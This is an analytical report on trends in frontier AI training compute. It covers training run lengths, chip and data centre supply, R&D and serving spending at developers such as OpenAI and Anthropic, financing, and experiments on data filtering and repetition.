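GPT-3 trained for 15 days. Two years later, Google's PaLM trained for 64 days. GPT-4 trained for about three months, and run lengths then stayed at about that level. Grok 3 used 17 times as much compute as GPT-4 but trained for slightly less time.

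The list covers only six models, and some of the run lengths are uncertain. GPT-4's 95 days is the middle of the leaked range, and the round numbers for Gemini and Grok 3 also look like estimates. GPT-4.5 isn't on the list, and if it trained for close to the 165 days at the top of Epoch AI's range, run lengths were still rising in 2024. Even so, the plateau makes the 2027 date doubtful. Run length would reach the limit around April 2028 if it started growing 1.4-fold a year again from Grok 3's 90 days, and would never reach it if three months has become the norm.

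The plateau at three months is too far below the nine-month limit for that limit to explain it. Rahman's figure of 4.5 months, which assumes developers can't add chips mid-run, comes closer. Developers may also have seen little to gain from longer runs, because the theoretical optimum is so broad.

Some runs have lasted longer, but not among the very largest models. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained for 296 days by Epoch AI's count, well over the six-month maximum in the 2023 comparison of past runs. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained its language model Falcon-180B for 180 days, using less than a fifth of GPT-4's compute.

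### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Epoch AI has split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three factors. It used models of all kinds that were in the top ten by compute at release, excluding those fine-tuned from an existing base model. Because the factors multiply, each factor's share of the growth is the logarithm of its growth rate divided by the sum of all three logarithms.

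| Source of growth | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 40% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |

Utilization may also have contributed. It rose about 1.1-fold a year among the 22 models with an estimate, but Epoch AI left it out because the data were poor.

Epoch AI still credits longer runs with about a third of the growth since 2018, on the same page where it reports that run length has grown 1.4-fold a year. With compute growing fivefold, that rate gives a much smaller share:

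ln 1.4 / ln 5 = 0.34 / 1.61 = 21 percent

The two figures cover different models and periods. Run length has grown by a factor of 1.53 a year among the top ten models of all kinds since 2018, and by a factor of 1.4 a year among the top five language models since 2020. Using 1.4 in the first calculation lowers the share from 33 to 28 percent.

The rest of the gap comes from using a different total growth rate. The three rates in the table multiply to only 3.6-fold a year, although training compute in that dataset grew 4.2-fold. The figures differ because Epoch AI fitted each rate to whichever models had the necessary data. The rate for language models is higher still, at fivefold a year. Dividing by this larger total lowers the share from 28 to 21 percent.

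For today's language models, a fifth is the better figure for the share of compute growth that came from longer runs. When Epoch AI kept only the top five models as a check, the share from additional chips rose from 40 to 48 percent, which also supports this figure. However, a fifth is an average over several years, and longer runs contributed nothing to the growth between GPT-4 and Grok 3.

If run length stopped growing and other trends continued, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year (5 / 1.4). A tenfold increase would then take about 22 months instead of 17. Developers can make up the difference with more chips, though, and Epoch AI expects that some would build clusters faster or spread runs over several sites. Developers seem to have compensated this way already, since training compute grew about 4.3-fold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 3 without longer runs.

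This kind of split can't establish what caused the growth. A developer that expects a large cluster next spring may keep this autumn's run short, and one that can't get more chips may train for longer. The table would show the first case as growth from chips and the second as growth from time, even though chip supply determined the run length in both cases.

### The largest runs known in 2026

In a summary from July 2026 or later, Epoch AI named Grok 4's training run as the largest known. For newer models, outsiders know little more than the number of chips or the size of the company's fleet.

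| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 0.6–5.6 × 10²⁶ | Benchmark scores for the low end, likely cluster and duration for the rest |
| Grok 3 (February 2025) | 3.5 or 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Training time, cluster and statements from xAI |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Comparison with similar models |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | About 5 × 10²⁶ | Scaled up from Grok 3 |
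| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | About 10²⁷ | Anthropic's total compute |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | No published estimate | More than 100,000 chips, duration unknown |

The estimate for Grok 3 is the most reliable of these. Epoch AI rates it as high-precision, although two Epoch AI pages give values that differ by a factor of 1.3.

The estimate of Grok 4's training compute, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is less certain. Epoch AI scaled up what it knew about Grok 3 using xAI's public statements, which Epoch calls "often vague", and arrived at 246 million H100-hours. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so reaching 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that many hours would require 57 percent utilization. At the usual 30 to 50 percent, the total would be only 2.6 to 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, perhaps no more than Grok 3's. xAI may have used faster 8-bit arithmetic for part of the training,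 or one of the two estimates may be wrong.

Differences in numerical precision also make other comparisons harder. Epoch AI counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, and an H100 can do about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit as in 16-bit. A developer that switches to 8-bit can therefore roughly double its FLOP count on the same chips in the same time.

The figure for Mythos, an Anthropic model, is speculation by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model's capabilities, quotes his estimate of around 10²⁷ FLOP, "based on Anthropic's overall compute supply". To estimate one run's compute from a company's total compute, an outsider has to guess how many chips the run used, for how long and at what utilization. If each guess could be wrong by a factor of 1.5, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of more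 than three. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that 10²⁷ is roughly what Epoch AI's long-run trend predicts, so even if Greenblatt is right, Mythos wasn't unusually large for its date. It would still have come earlier than Josh You of Epoch AI forecast in 2025, when he told Transformer not to expect a new pretraining run of that size until 2027.

OpenAI has released one firm figure for GPT-6 Astra, the number of chips used in pretraining. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI's Aidan Clark described pretraining the model on more than 100,000 chips at the Stargate site in Texas. It was the company's largest training project so far. If these were Nvidia Blackwell chips, each with a peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 100,000 of them would perform 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent utilization.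 The 90 days is an assumption, and a run twice as long would use twice the compute.

Extrapolating from GPT-3 to December 2026 gives a training run of 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP if compute grows fourfold a year and 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP if it grows fivefold. No public estimate is close to the higher figure. Either the largest runs have fallen behind the fivefold trend, or companies have done larger runs without disclosing enough for anyone to estimate their size.

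### What the databases leave out

There is little recent data on run length. Epoch AI's list has three entries from 2025 and none after July of that year. Of the three, only Grok 3 was near the frontier; the others were a weather model and a mid-sized language model from LG. When a company doesn't disclose its training compute, Epoch AI can estimate it from benchmark scores, but run length can't be estimated that way. The 1.4-fold trend therefore describes the years up to early 2025, and nobody outside the companies can say whether it has continued.

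The models with good records may also differ from the rest. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which forecasts how many models will cross various compute thresholds, lists selection effects in its underlying database as a limitation. Epoch AI warns that its counts probably miss some models well below the frontier, which are less likely to count as notable or to have public documentation. At the frontier, disclosure is the bigger problem, since the companies that reveal the most don't always have the best models.

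The largest model isn't always the most capable. According to Transformer, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5, though Epoch AI estimates that its final training run used less compute. A trend in the five largest models can therefore miss some of the best ones, and slower growth in their compute wouldn't necessarily mean slower progress.

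Defining a single run is also becoming harder. Epoch AI adds a base model's compute to that of any model built on it, records fine-tuning separately, and doesn't count several releases on one base as separate large runs. This worked well when post-training used little compute. But Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. When a company uses that much compute on an existing base model, two releases may share one pretraining run and still differ by months of computation.

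Synthetic data further blurs the boundary of a training run. If the K2 Team had used a model as large as its own to write its 10 trillion synthetic tokens, this would have taken about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, at two operations per active parameter per token. That is nearly a quarter of the compute for pretraining, and none of it would count as part of the run. Experiments and abandoned models don't count either. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took about 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024. For the Chinese developers, they estimate 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax over roughly the following year.

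The most serious gap for studying pace is in the dates. Epoch AI's trends use release dates, and GPT-4 was released seven months after its training ended. The run length list doesn't record when runs started, how long teams waited for chips, or why runs stopped. A 90-day run has the same entry whether the developer ended it because the text ran out, the next model needed the cluster, or a competitor was about to release something.

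## Records of chips, data centres and spending: how much hardware arrives and how much reaches training

Databases of training runs list the chips each run used, but not how many others the developer had. Estimates of a developer's total come from chip sales, data centre projects, power capacity and company accounts. Epoch AI converts all of these to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed.

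### How fast the supply grows

Epoch AI estimates that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed a little further since 2024, but the change isn't statistically significant, and Nvidia's accounts up to July 2026 included no sales of its new Rubin chips. Part of the 2.5-fold growth comes from better chips, because the computing power a dollar buys has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. The rest comes from spending, which has grown about 1.7-fold a year.

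New chips also need a building with enough power and cooling. According to Epoch AI's records of individual sites, the capacity of the largest single data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. Growth was slower before that. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months from 2019, as the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year.

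| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |
| World stock of AI computing power | About 3× | 2025 |
| Largest single data centre | 3.3× | Since August 2024 |
| OpenAI's computing power | About 4× | 2024 and 2025 |
| Training compute of the largest language models | 5× | Since 2020 |

Training compute has grown faster than any of these measures of supply. Longer runs once made up part of the difference, but run length hardly changed between GPT-4 and Grok 3, so developers could keep increasing compute at that rate only by using a larger share of the world's chips.

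Frontier developers can still expand faster than the world's supply of AI chips by taking a larger share of it. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimated that OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably had less than half. As an illustration, he supposed that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 percent and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach 80 percent within five. If the world's stock grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, those times would fall to 18 months and three years. After that, fourfold growth would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion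 in 2027.

### What each developer has

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gave estimates for five developers, covering all the chips each uses for research, training and serving users, whether owned or rented.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
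| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its power capacity over time. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert this power into H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides each year's new power among Nvidia's chip models in proportion to their sales, allowing for a delay between sale and use. This gives 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase in two years. Power rose less than tenfold, because newer chips do more work per watt.

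Epoch AI used typical rental prices to check these power-based figures against OpenAI's reported cloud bills of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. The two methods nearly agree for the end of 2025, at 1.74 million based on power and 1.64 million based on the bills. For the end of 2024, the billing estimate is 506,000, about a third higher than the power estimate. OpenAI's compute therefore grew about 4.5-fold during 2025 by the power method and 3.2-fold by the billing method.

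The estimate for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. That would be about three quarters of OpenAI's, yet Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year or paid less for them, or the memo may be wrong. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab also have wide intervals, because outsiders can estimate how many chips the parent companies own, but not how many are used to rank advertisements or, in Google's case, to serve outside customers.

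### Why larger orders take longer

In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that this growth would soon slow because of lead times, which they measured from planning a project for a new model to deploying the model. Returns on AI are uncertain, so investors won't pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. They will more likely pay for roughly a tenfold expansion and see what it earns before deciding on the next. Each expansion also takes longer than the last, because larger orders depend on things that are slower to build.

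| What the developer has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

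From the first row to the last, investment rises about 10,000-fold and lead time grows by four to five years, or roughly one year for each tenfold increase in investment. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing capacity at the time, and the stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but Edelman and Ho expected lengthening lead times to delay this until around 2035. The delay is so long because each expansion starts only after the results of the previous one are known.

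Edelman and Ho gave several reasons why the delay might be shorter. Better benchmarks could show investors what a model is worth before it earns anything. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and large sites can open one building at a time. Their headline estimate of a year per tenfold increase is also rough, and in one passage they considered four months instead of eight. Finally, the argument is about a developer's whole stock of chips, and they thought training compute could still grow fivefold a year for another one or two years if developers gave training a larger share of that stock.

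Data centre construction in 2026 supports the lead times better than it supports the forecast. Epoch AI now estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes 2.1 years to build. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, had about 510,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026, roughly two years after construction began, and Epoch AI expected it to reach a million in November. Some projects have moved much faster. Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. xAI built Colossus in 122 days after hearing that it would take 24 months, according to the company's *Our gigafactory of compute*.

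The table also omits high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins that memory to the processor. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies these two, rather than the processors themselves, as the production bottlenecks of 2025.

Spending by the two largest buyers sped up. OpenAI's cloud bill grew 2.4-fold in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

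They could grow so quickly partly because a developer can rent data centres that others have already built. Edelman and Ho's table lists renting as an option only below $30 million. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. If the rent covered Colossus 1 alone, it would come to $5.70 per H100-hour. In their study of Chinese developers, Denain and Wu assumed $1.50 to $3.00. The real price is lower than $5.70 because the rent also covers part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI suspects that it still includes a large premium. Lead times limit the industry as a whole, but a company with enough money can outbid others for chips that are already running.

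A slowdown may appear first in the size of the largest single site. The largest site's capacity rose from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 1.5 million in November 2026, doubling slightly faster than every seven months. On that trend, it would reach 6 million by January 2028. Epoch AI expects the largest site by then to be Hyperion, with 3.7 million, which would mean growth of only about 2.2-fold a year. But a project as fast as Colossus could still start and finish between November 2026 and January 2028.

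### How much goes to final training runs

Developers use most of their chips for work other than training their next release. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about 10 percent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 23 percent at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai.

For the two Chinese companies, the totals come from the documents they published when they listed their shares in Hong Kong: $141 million for MiniMax over four quarters and $216 million for Z.ai. Denain and Wu matched these with models released one quarter later, because a company pays for training some months before it publishes the result. They then turned each model's training compute into a cost:

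cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization and price are both guesses. For pretraining, Denain and Wu let utilization range from 15 to 35 percent, below the usual figure because the companies trained on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs $5.6 million with the lowest utilization and highest price, and $1.2 million with the highest utilization and lowest price. They combined these uncertainties by drawing 50,000 random sets of values and calculating the result for each. The cost of reinforcement learning is harder to estimate because the model spends much of its time writing out attempts and utilization is lower. The article gives that utilization as 5 to 20 percent in one place and 1 to 10 percent in another.

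Much of the difference between MiniMax and the others comes from its video model Hailuo 02. The model took an estimated 40 percent of MiniMax's final training compute, but the 90 percent interval for its cost runs from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 percent, with an interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. This figure is too low because Denain and Wu could exclude Hailuo's training runs but not the experiments behind them. Z.ai's share is probably too high because its reported spending covers only services it bought from others and excludes research on its own hardware.

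These are also shares of spending. Final runs' share of computation would be higher, because they keep their chips busy, while experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and idle time. If final runs take 10 percent of the chip-hours at 40 percent utilization, and everything else runs at 20 percent, final runs perform 18 percent of the FLOP.

Denain and Wu hoped that share listings by SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI would provide more data. SpaceX, which merged with xAI, and Anthropic have since published their filings, but neither filing settles how much of the spending goes to training. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that OpenAI's listing is now expected next year. Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that $7.72 billion of SpaceX's $10.1 billion capital spending in the first quarter of 2026 went to AI. But the company uses its Colossus sites both to train Grok and to run it for users,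 according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). The research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same period of 2025. That total also combines research with serving customers.

### Competition from paying users

Other sources separate the two uses for some companies. The table combines Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at three companies with its estimates for OpenAI. The 2024 OpenAI figures come from a summary on Longterm Wiki.

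| Company and period | R&D compute | Compute for serving users | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $2 billion | 71% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half of $16.3 billion | About half | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

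The figures for Anthropic come from press reports of its projections late in the year, so they are less certain than those for the Chinese companies. OpenAI's figures for the two years suggest that serving users takes a larger share of compute as a company's revenue grows. OpenAI's R&D compute still grew in 2025, but by much less than its total compute.

Customers felt this competition in April 2026, when Anthropic's capacity wasn't keeping up with demand and paying users ran into usage limits and outages (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026). Developers have to order capacity before they know how many customers they will have. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that several frontier developers feared they had bought too little. By May the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year. Even Nvidia's own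 researchers were short of computing capacity. "We're all supply constrained," Bryan Catanzaro, who leads the team behind the company's Nemotron models, told Fortune (2026).

Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla tried to measure the shortage in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). They imagined that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, were serving one large open model, Kimi K2.6. A chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast it can process requests, while its memory speed limits how fast it can generate answers, because it has to fetch the model's parameters again for every token. They calculated the time for each stage and adjusted the result to match 111 benchmark tests.

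The chips could produce an estimated 20 billion tokens a second if each request was 8,000 tokens long, but only 500 million if each was 128,000 tokens long, as in a long session with a coding agent. Estimated demand was 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, so there was plenty of capacity for short requests but possibly too little for the longest ones. Capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold.

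The tenfold figure is the weakest part of the analysis. It comes from token counts at Google and across all providers, which don't separate large models from small ones, or input from output. Demand also depends on price. If large models become scarce, they will cost more and many users will switch to smaller ones. Capacity has since grown faster than forecast, at least for agents. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it had grown 4.6-fold in one year, although raw computing power had grown only 2.6-fold. Even so, demand would have to be growing less than half as fast as Emberson and Sevilla thought for supply to keep up.

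A shortage of this kind makes training more expensive even for a developer that already has the chips, because those chips could be serving paying customers instead. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP at 40 percent utilization takes about 700 million H100-hours, which cost $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion at Denain and Wu's prices. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute, including compute for research. At that rate, the same chip time could have brought in $2.2 billion to $4.4 billion if enough customers were waiting. The amount would probably be higher, because the average includes research chips, which earn nothing directly.

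### Whether money is the limit

Some people in the industry think the main shortage is capital. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre typically requires $38 billion up front, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost at up to $50 billion. The technology news outlet The Information calls capital the primary bottleneck, citing a projection of 156 gigawatts of demand by 2030, which would cost about $7 trillion.

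By contrast, Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. Campbell Hutcheson's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that investors provided for it. About $34.5 billion was for Google's AI chips, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Investors accepted 5.75 percent interest on the largest part of the guaranteed debt and asked for 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. Another $15.2 billion was for five data centres, and Google partly guaranteed the rent.

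Investors thus lent against revenue that Anthropic didn't yet have, although mostly with a guarantee from a richer company. As of October 2026, Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). It had also committed to spending $542 billion to $567 billion on compute and infrastructure (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). About a quarter of that is for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Since Anthropic has this much cash and orders capacity two to five years ahead, it is limited by how long capacity takes to arrive rather than by money.

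In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic also paid about $5 billion, roughly half its compute bill, for short-term compute at higher prices. A company could get capacity sooner by paying more, but this reduced its profit margin.

The industry is closer to a financial limit than Anthropic is. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from shareholders or use savings to keep building.

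### How far a final run could grow without new chips

If final runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, the company could in principle have made them ten times as large without buying more chips. Share of spending understates share of FLOP, but it is the right measure here because the company would be moving chip time from experiments to final runs. However, the tenth is a yearly average, and a run can only use the chips that exist while it is under way.

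GPT-4.5 is a better test. It probably trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s in the middle of 2024. OpenAI's fleet grew from 103,000 to 386,000 H100-equivalents that year, so the company would have had about 200,000 midway through the run, and GPT-4.5 would have used 20 to 50 percent of them. With the entire fleet, the run could have been two to five times as large. Serving users took two sevenths of OpenAI's compute spending that year. If OpenAI had kept that share of its chips for users and stopped all experiments during the run, the run could have been 1.4 to 3.6 times as large.

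The share of OpenAI's chips needed for a 10²⁷ FLOP training run fell quickly during 2025. Josh You, who called such a run irresponsible, told Transformer that it would have used about half of the company's chips for three months that year, assuming a fleet of 500,000. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had only 386,000 at the start of 2025, so the roughly 320,000 H100s needed for the run would have been 83 percent of the fleet. By the end of the year they would have been 18 percent, and a run of that size in early 2026 would still have left most of OpenAI's R&D chips free.

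A developer can go well beyond the largest known runs by giving training a larger share of its existing chips, but the gain comes only once and can't sustain fivefold yearly growth for long. At that rate, doubling the share provides about five months of growth and tripling it about eight. Using half of OpenAI's end-of-2025 fleet for 90 days, or roughly all its R&D chips, would have produced 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about five times the estimate for Grok 4. Fourfold yearly growth since GPT-3 would bring the largest run to that size in December 2026. Fivefold growth would bring it to 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP by then, which requires about 3.6 million H100-equivalents for 90 days. If OpenAI's fleet kept quadrupling, it would have had about that many in total in the middle of 2026. Faster 8-bit arithmetic could halve the number required, but the run would still take half the fleet.

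Such a run also displaces valuable experiments. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that developers need these experiments to be sure of their methods before they commit to a large run. Some chips aren't available for training. About a tenth of Anthropic's computing power in 2025 served its models through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a developer may have no control over those machines.

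Weak evidence suggests that final runs have begun to take a larger share of R&D compute. If Anthropic's Mythos Preview took 10²⁷ FLOP, as Ryan Greenblatt guessed, the run would have cost between a quarter and a half of what Anthropic spent on R&D compute in 2025. But the company was growing so fast that it may have paid for much of the run in 2026.

The location of the chips may matter more than their number. If the 100,000 or more chips that pretrained GPT-6 Astra in Texas were Blackwells, they were equivalent to at least 250,000 H100s, or 14 percent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's records, the Abilene site also had the equivalent of 250,000 H100s from December 2025 until at least late March 2026. If OpenAI trained the model in those months, it used the whole site, and a larger run would have required linking several data centres or waiting for the next buildings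 to open.

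## Experiments on training data: what more or better data is worth in compute

Better training data can reduce the number of chips a developer needs. To measure this effect, researchers train models that differ only in their data, then work out how much more compute the model with the worse data needs to match the other. If it needs three times as much, the better data has a compute multiplier of three.

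Comparing a single pair of models is unreliable, because models improve more with scale on some datasets than on others. A more careful method is to train models of many sizes on each dataset, plot score against compute for each dataset, and measure the horizontal distance between the curves. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) does this with more than 500 models, trained with between 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOP.

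Such curves usually build on a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022, known as the Chinchilla law after one of their models:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments, including E, the error no model can avoid. For a fixed amount of compute, about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss, so the two should grow in proportion. Compute then grows with the square of the number of tokens, so a developer that doubles its supply of useful text can use four times the compute well.

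The formula treats all tokens as equal. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) proposes an explicit term for data quality, but most experiments only compare one dataset with another.

### Filtering web text

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that contains a lot of advertising, duplication and gibberish. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) set up a controlled comparison of ways to clean it. They extracted 240 trillion tokens from the archive, fixed the training recipe for models of 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and ran 416 experiments with different datasets and amounts of compute. Changing only the model used to filter the text raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, from 35 to 44 percent.

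The best filter kept 3.8 trillion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion of them scored 64 percent on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66 percent with 6.6 times as much compute. That ratio overstates the filter's value, because the last several trillion tokens of Llama's training added little. Llama's compute implies about 15 trillion tokens, or more than 1,800 per parameter. Meta trained a small model far past the compute-efficient point so that it would be cheap to run.

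The later study of 500 models gives a fairer figure. Its method ranks web pages by how closely they resemble the practice questions of standard benchmarks and keeps the highest-ranked. This gave a compute multiplier of 2.1 over Li and colleagues' filtered dataset and 4.7 over the unfiltered pool. Dividing 4.7 by 2.1 gives the older filter a multiplier of about 2.2 over the unfiltered pool. With frontier training compute growing fivefold a year, a multiplier of 2.1 or 2.2 is worth about half a year of growth.

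Some of the 2.1 comes from training the models on pages chosen to resemble the benchmarks used to evaluate them. When the same team chose pages using 39 other benchmarks, the models still matched or beat those trained on pages chosen by the older filters, but the gain was smaller.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes using Llama 3 70B to score 460,000 pages for educational value, then training a small classifier to imitate the scores and cut 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. A 1.71-billion-parameter model reached 33.6 percent on MMLU after training on 38 billion tokens of the educational text. A model of the same size needed 300 billion tokens of Matrix, the next-best dataset on that exam, to do as well. The educational text therefore required about one-eighth as much training compute to reach that score, but the gain was specific to exam-like tests. The educational text matched Wikipedia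 and academic papers better than the broader dataset did, but was a worse match for ordinary web writing.

Filtering takes very little compute. Classifying all 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 H100-hours, whereas a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 700 million. But filtering reduces the supply of text, which becomes a problem as models grow. In the study of 500 models, the best share of the pool to keep was the top 3 percent at 10²⁰ FLOP and an estimated 30 percent at 10²³ FLOP.

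In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a random 670 million tokens of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of the same text, making as many passes as helped. Small models always did better with most of the filters. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered text once they had trained long enough. Larger models even gained from extra documents whose words had been shuffled into random order, apparently because models can still learn from them which words occur together.

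The experiment's results reflect data scarcity as much as quality, because the strictest filter left only 2 percent of the sample, about 14 million tokens, which the models had to read repeatedly. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the whole of Common Crawl would overtake RefinedWeb, a moderately filtered version, only at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is a thousand times 10²⁷ FLOP, and more than four years away at fivefold annual growth. Until then filtering still helps, but developers of larger models should filter less strictly. Li and colleagues' 3.8 trillion tokens would cover less than a tenth of the text that a 10²⁷ FLOP run needs at 20 tokens per parameter.

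### Reading the same text again

A developer short of good text can train on it more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues made the standard measurement in 2023. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) sums up their result: up to four passes are nearly as good as fresh text, and further passes quickly lose value. They expressed this as an effective number of tokens, which replaces D in the Chinchilla law:

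effective tokens = fresh tokens × [1 + R × (1 − e^(−r/R))]

Here r is the number of extra passes over the text. However large r is, the repeats are never worth more than R times the original.

Muennighoff and colleagues used one value of R for all models. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that it falls as models grow. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens, adding up to 120 billion repeated or rewritten ones. At 20 fresh tokens per parameter, their fitted formula gives these values:

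| Parameters | Three extra passes are worth | Unlimited passes are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 2.1 × the fresh text | 4.0 × |
| 7 billion | 1.3 × | 1.5 × |
| 2.9 trillion | 0.12 × | 0.12 × |

The last row uses the efficient model size for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. If its estimate were right, repeating data would be almost useless at the frontier. But the estimate extends the fit to a model nearly 5,000 times larger than any Qin and colleagues trained, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than the exact number.

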